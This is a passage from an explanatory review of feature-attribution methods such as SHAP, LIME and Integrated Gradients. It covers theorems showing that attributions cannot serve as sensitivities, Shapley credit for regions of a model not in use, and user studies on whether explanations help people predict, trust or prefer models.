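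The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. Linearity and completeness require that feature's score to equal the prediction minus the average output over the reference data. Changing the function outside a range around the input changes this average, and so the score, but leaves the function inside the range unchanged. A model can therefore combine any behaviour near the input with any score.

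For example, let x be an applicant's income in units of $50,000, with 0 as the reference, and let the applicant have x = 2. Three loan models might score this applicant as follows:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 | Output at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| B: x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| C: 5 − 4.5x up to 1, then x/2 | 5 | 1 | −4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

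Models A and B give income the same attribution, but a $10,000 raise helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. Models A and C are identical for every income above $50,000, but their attributions have opposite signs.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients and to Shapley values with interventional removal. Conditional Shapley values don't meet the linearity condition, because they can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they lack completeness, but LIME can fail in the same way. With one feature there are only two masks, so an unpenalised surrogate passes through both outputs and gives the same scores of 1, 1 and −4.

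The slope has the right sign in all three rows. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient is always enough to distinguish a nearly flat model from a steeper one, while complete and linear methods fail to do so. But the gradient doesn't show how far the slope continues. Model B has a slope of 1 at x = 1.4, and a user who relied on it would not expect the output to start falling at 1.5.

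The attributions in the table correctly give the change in output if the applicant's income fell to zero. The output would fall by 1 under A and B and rise by 4 under C. The theorem shows only that contributions can't be used as sensitivities, not that they are meaningless. It is also more specific than Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, but not that this can be the neighbourhood around the explained input.

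People use contributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

The main objection to the theorem is that it concerns worst cases, and real models may behave much better. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a result about averages. One example uses the functions ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and reference data with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 3/4. The slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is a/4 − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. This class of functions is far too simple for the main theorem to apply.

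They also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then checked whether the scores could be used to infer whether raising the feature gives a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output reacts strongly to the feature.

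SHAP and Integrated Gradients scored close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method scored close to chance on images. The LIME in this test fitted its surrogate to samples drawn with Gaussian noise around the input, which makes it similar to SmoothGrad, so its scores are little evidence of how LIME performs with masks or bins.

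### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model can test directly whether the output depends on a feature within some range, rather than infer it from attributions. They can try random values of the feature in that range and see whether the output changes. This test never gives a false positive. If there is a known limit on how steep the model can be, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks exponentially with the number of values tried.

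Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose slope is at most 1. About 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, about a dozen runs are enough. The runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features that change together, so testing this way works best for narrow questions. The user also has to specify exactly what they want to know, which they don't have to do to get a list of attributions.

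### Credit for parts of the model not in use

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel prove a related result about Shapley values. Suppose a model predicts a home's electricity use for one day. On cold days the prediction depends on the insulation, and on hot days it depends on the air conditioner, rising by 10 units for every kilowatt of the air conditioner's power. Half of all days are hot, and this home's air conditioner is 4 kilowatts more powerful than average.

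On a cold day, the model's output doesn't depend on the air conditioner, so the air conditioner's gradient is zero, but its Shapley value is +10. In half of the orders, the air conditioner is added before the temperature, so the calculation still averages over hot and cold days and the extra power adds 4 × 10 × 1/2 = 20 units. In the other half, the temperature is already set to cold and the air conditioner adds nothing, so the average over all orders is 10.

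For any model that is linear within box-shaped regions of its inputs, the theorem gives each Shapley value as a sum over all the regions, including those that don't contain the explained input. The theorem assumes exact values and independent features, so neither sampling error nor correlation between features causes the problem. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME also has trouble identifying the locally important features of such a model. The formula fits models built from decision trees more closely than neural networks, whose regions usually aren't boxes.

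They describe the features that get this unwanted credit as irrelevant to the output, but by their own formula, a feature gets a score of zero if the model never uses it, either within a region or to decide which region applies. The air conditioner gets credit because it matters on hot days and the reference data include hot days. If the reference data included only cold days, its Shapley value would be zero. A user who wants to know what matters on cold days can therefore change the reference data, if they know that the model treats hot and cold days differently.

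Amoukou and Brunel instead propose R-LOCO, which refits the model without a feature and measures how much accuracy falls. It then groups cases with similar drops and gives each case its group's average. This finds features that help predict the outcome in a given region, which is not quite the same as explaining one fixed model.

### Predicting the model

The theorems don't show whether explanations help people in practice, since people also bring common sense and knowledge of the subject. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help, using 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students tried to predict the answers of two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

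The students took two kinds of test. In *forward simulation*, they studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In *counterfactual simulation*, they saw a case, the model's answer and an altered version of the case, and predicted the model's answer for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the model's original answer, then with one. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that guessing the true label would not help.

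| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data | 70.7% | +11.3 points | ±8.8 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | ±9.6 |

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on both datasets. Of the ten combinations, only LIME on census data showed a clear improvement, and that result (p = 0.014) would not be significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons. The margins of error are also wide enough that the other methods could have useful effects the study did not detect. The study did not include SHAP or gradients.

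One of the film reviews shows how LIME can mislead. The review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the altered version replaced these with "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". The model's answer changed from positive to negative. LIME had given each of the five words in its explanation a weight below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91, so a reader would have had no reason to expect the change from the explanation. LIME estimates the effect of deleting words, but the test replaced them.

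The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets, including the one where it made little difference. The ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

Some recent studies use language models as test subjects. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 used SHAP scores to predict whether a model's output would be higher, lower or about the same in a changed case. They were right 53.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for always answering "higher". Adding a written explanation raised their accuracy to 57.9%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

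These results may not carry over to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation, and its accuracy is then a poor measure of how informative the explanation was. It also reports that a language model's own written reasoning helps others predict that model much more than feature attributions put into words do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares the same two kinds of explanation.

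### Trusting the model

In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on trust. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten photographs:

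| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from seeing them again or from taking the repeated question as a hint. LIME could also show this fault easily, because snow fills whole patches of a picture. Still, almost every student found it, and the fall in trust was justified.

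The same paper describes a more practical test with the newsgroup classifier that relied on irrelevant words. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% on held-out messages to 57.3% on web pages about religion. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two usually picked the one that did better on web pages, even though the other was more accurate on held-out messages. They did so more often with LIME's explanations than with ones made by greedily removing words. In another experiment, different workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this improved its accuracy on the web pages, and each person spent under four minutes per round.

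A good explanation can also lower trust by revealing bias. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 438 people a loan model that was more likely to approve men than women. Each person saw one of six displays, including LIME's bar chart and two of SHAP's charts. People understood the model best with LIME's chart, with a comprehension score of 41.2, compared with 39.7 and 38.7 for SHAP's. Every display used the same contribution values and feature order, with SHAP's order as the default, so these results compare chart designs rather than the LIME and SHAP methods. They show that people's understanding depends on how the values are drawn as well as on the values themselves.

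People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice its bias. In a follow-up experiment, making the model fairer raised trust. Higher trust is therefore a sign of a better explanation only if that trust is warranted.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, either with no explanation or with one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they replaced absent features.

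None of the eight versions measurably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation, and the margins of error were wide enough that a modest gain is possible. But three versions clearly raised participants' confidence. With conditional removal, for instance, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high.

The automated tests gave little indication of what the analysts would find useful. Replacing absent features with zero scored best on a deletion test but got the lowest clarity ratings. The study covers only one family of methods, and it measured the analysts' decisions about cases, not their predictions of the model's behaviour.

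Earlier comparisons of LIME and SHAP had broadly similar results. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites an experiment in which both methods made a model easier to interpret but did not significantly improve trust or task performance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

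### Liking the explanation

It is much easier to ask people which explanation they prefer than to test what they learn from it. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, collected 4,970 choices from 455 people recruited online. Each question showed a model's prediction with two explanations and asked which was better. The table shows how often people chose a method when it was one of the two:

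| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heart signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 90% | 44% | 71% | 85% |
| LIME | 48% | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| SHAP | 34% | 60% | 35% | 33% |
| Saliency maps | 39% | not tested | 46% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 51% | not tested | 48% | 42% |
| Anchor (a rule that keeps the prediction fixed) | 39% | 26% | not tested | not tested |

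People preferred LIME to the other methods for tweets, but for other kinds of data they preferred to see similar training examples, a form of explanation that doesn't score features. One reason, Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest, is that people may like a method less when it highlights the sky in a picture of an aeroplane, because they expect the aeroplane to be the evidence. But this kind of explanation exposed the husky classifier, so a method can rate worse in a preference study because it reveals a fault.

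Other studies measure whether the scores match people's judgements. Lundberg and Lee, for example, compared SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT with people's explanations of a sickness score and of three men's winnings. They assumed that a good explanation should agree with one from a person who understands the model. The participants already knew how the output was calculated, so their agreement with SHAP doesn't show that its scores would help someone understand an unfamiliar model.

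*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) compared explanations with people's ratings of the emotional tone of words and with regions people had marked in photographs. Methods that did well on the paper's automated test also tended to agree with the human annotations, and Integrated Gradients did best overall. This is evidence that the two kinds of measure can agree, but if a model identifies wolves by the snow around them, an accurate explanation should highlight the snow, even if people marked the wolf.

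Preference studies are still common in papers that introduce new methods. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked image explanations from LIME, Grad-CAM and two Shapley-based methods, and they preferred the paper's own method. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) measured performance as well as preference. In its performance test, 43 people guessed the object in photographs masked according to different explanations. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with the paper's own Shapley-based method, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other Shapley-based methods.

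When the same people chose the best explanation, they picked the paper's own method in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in at most 15%, although Grad-CAM had led to slightly more correct guesses. Even the guessing task doesn't show whether people could predict the model's behaviour, because any mask that leaves the object recognisable can score well, including one drawn by hand without running the model.
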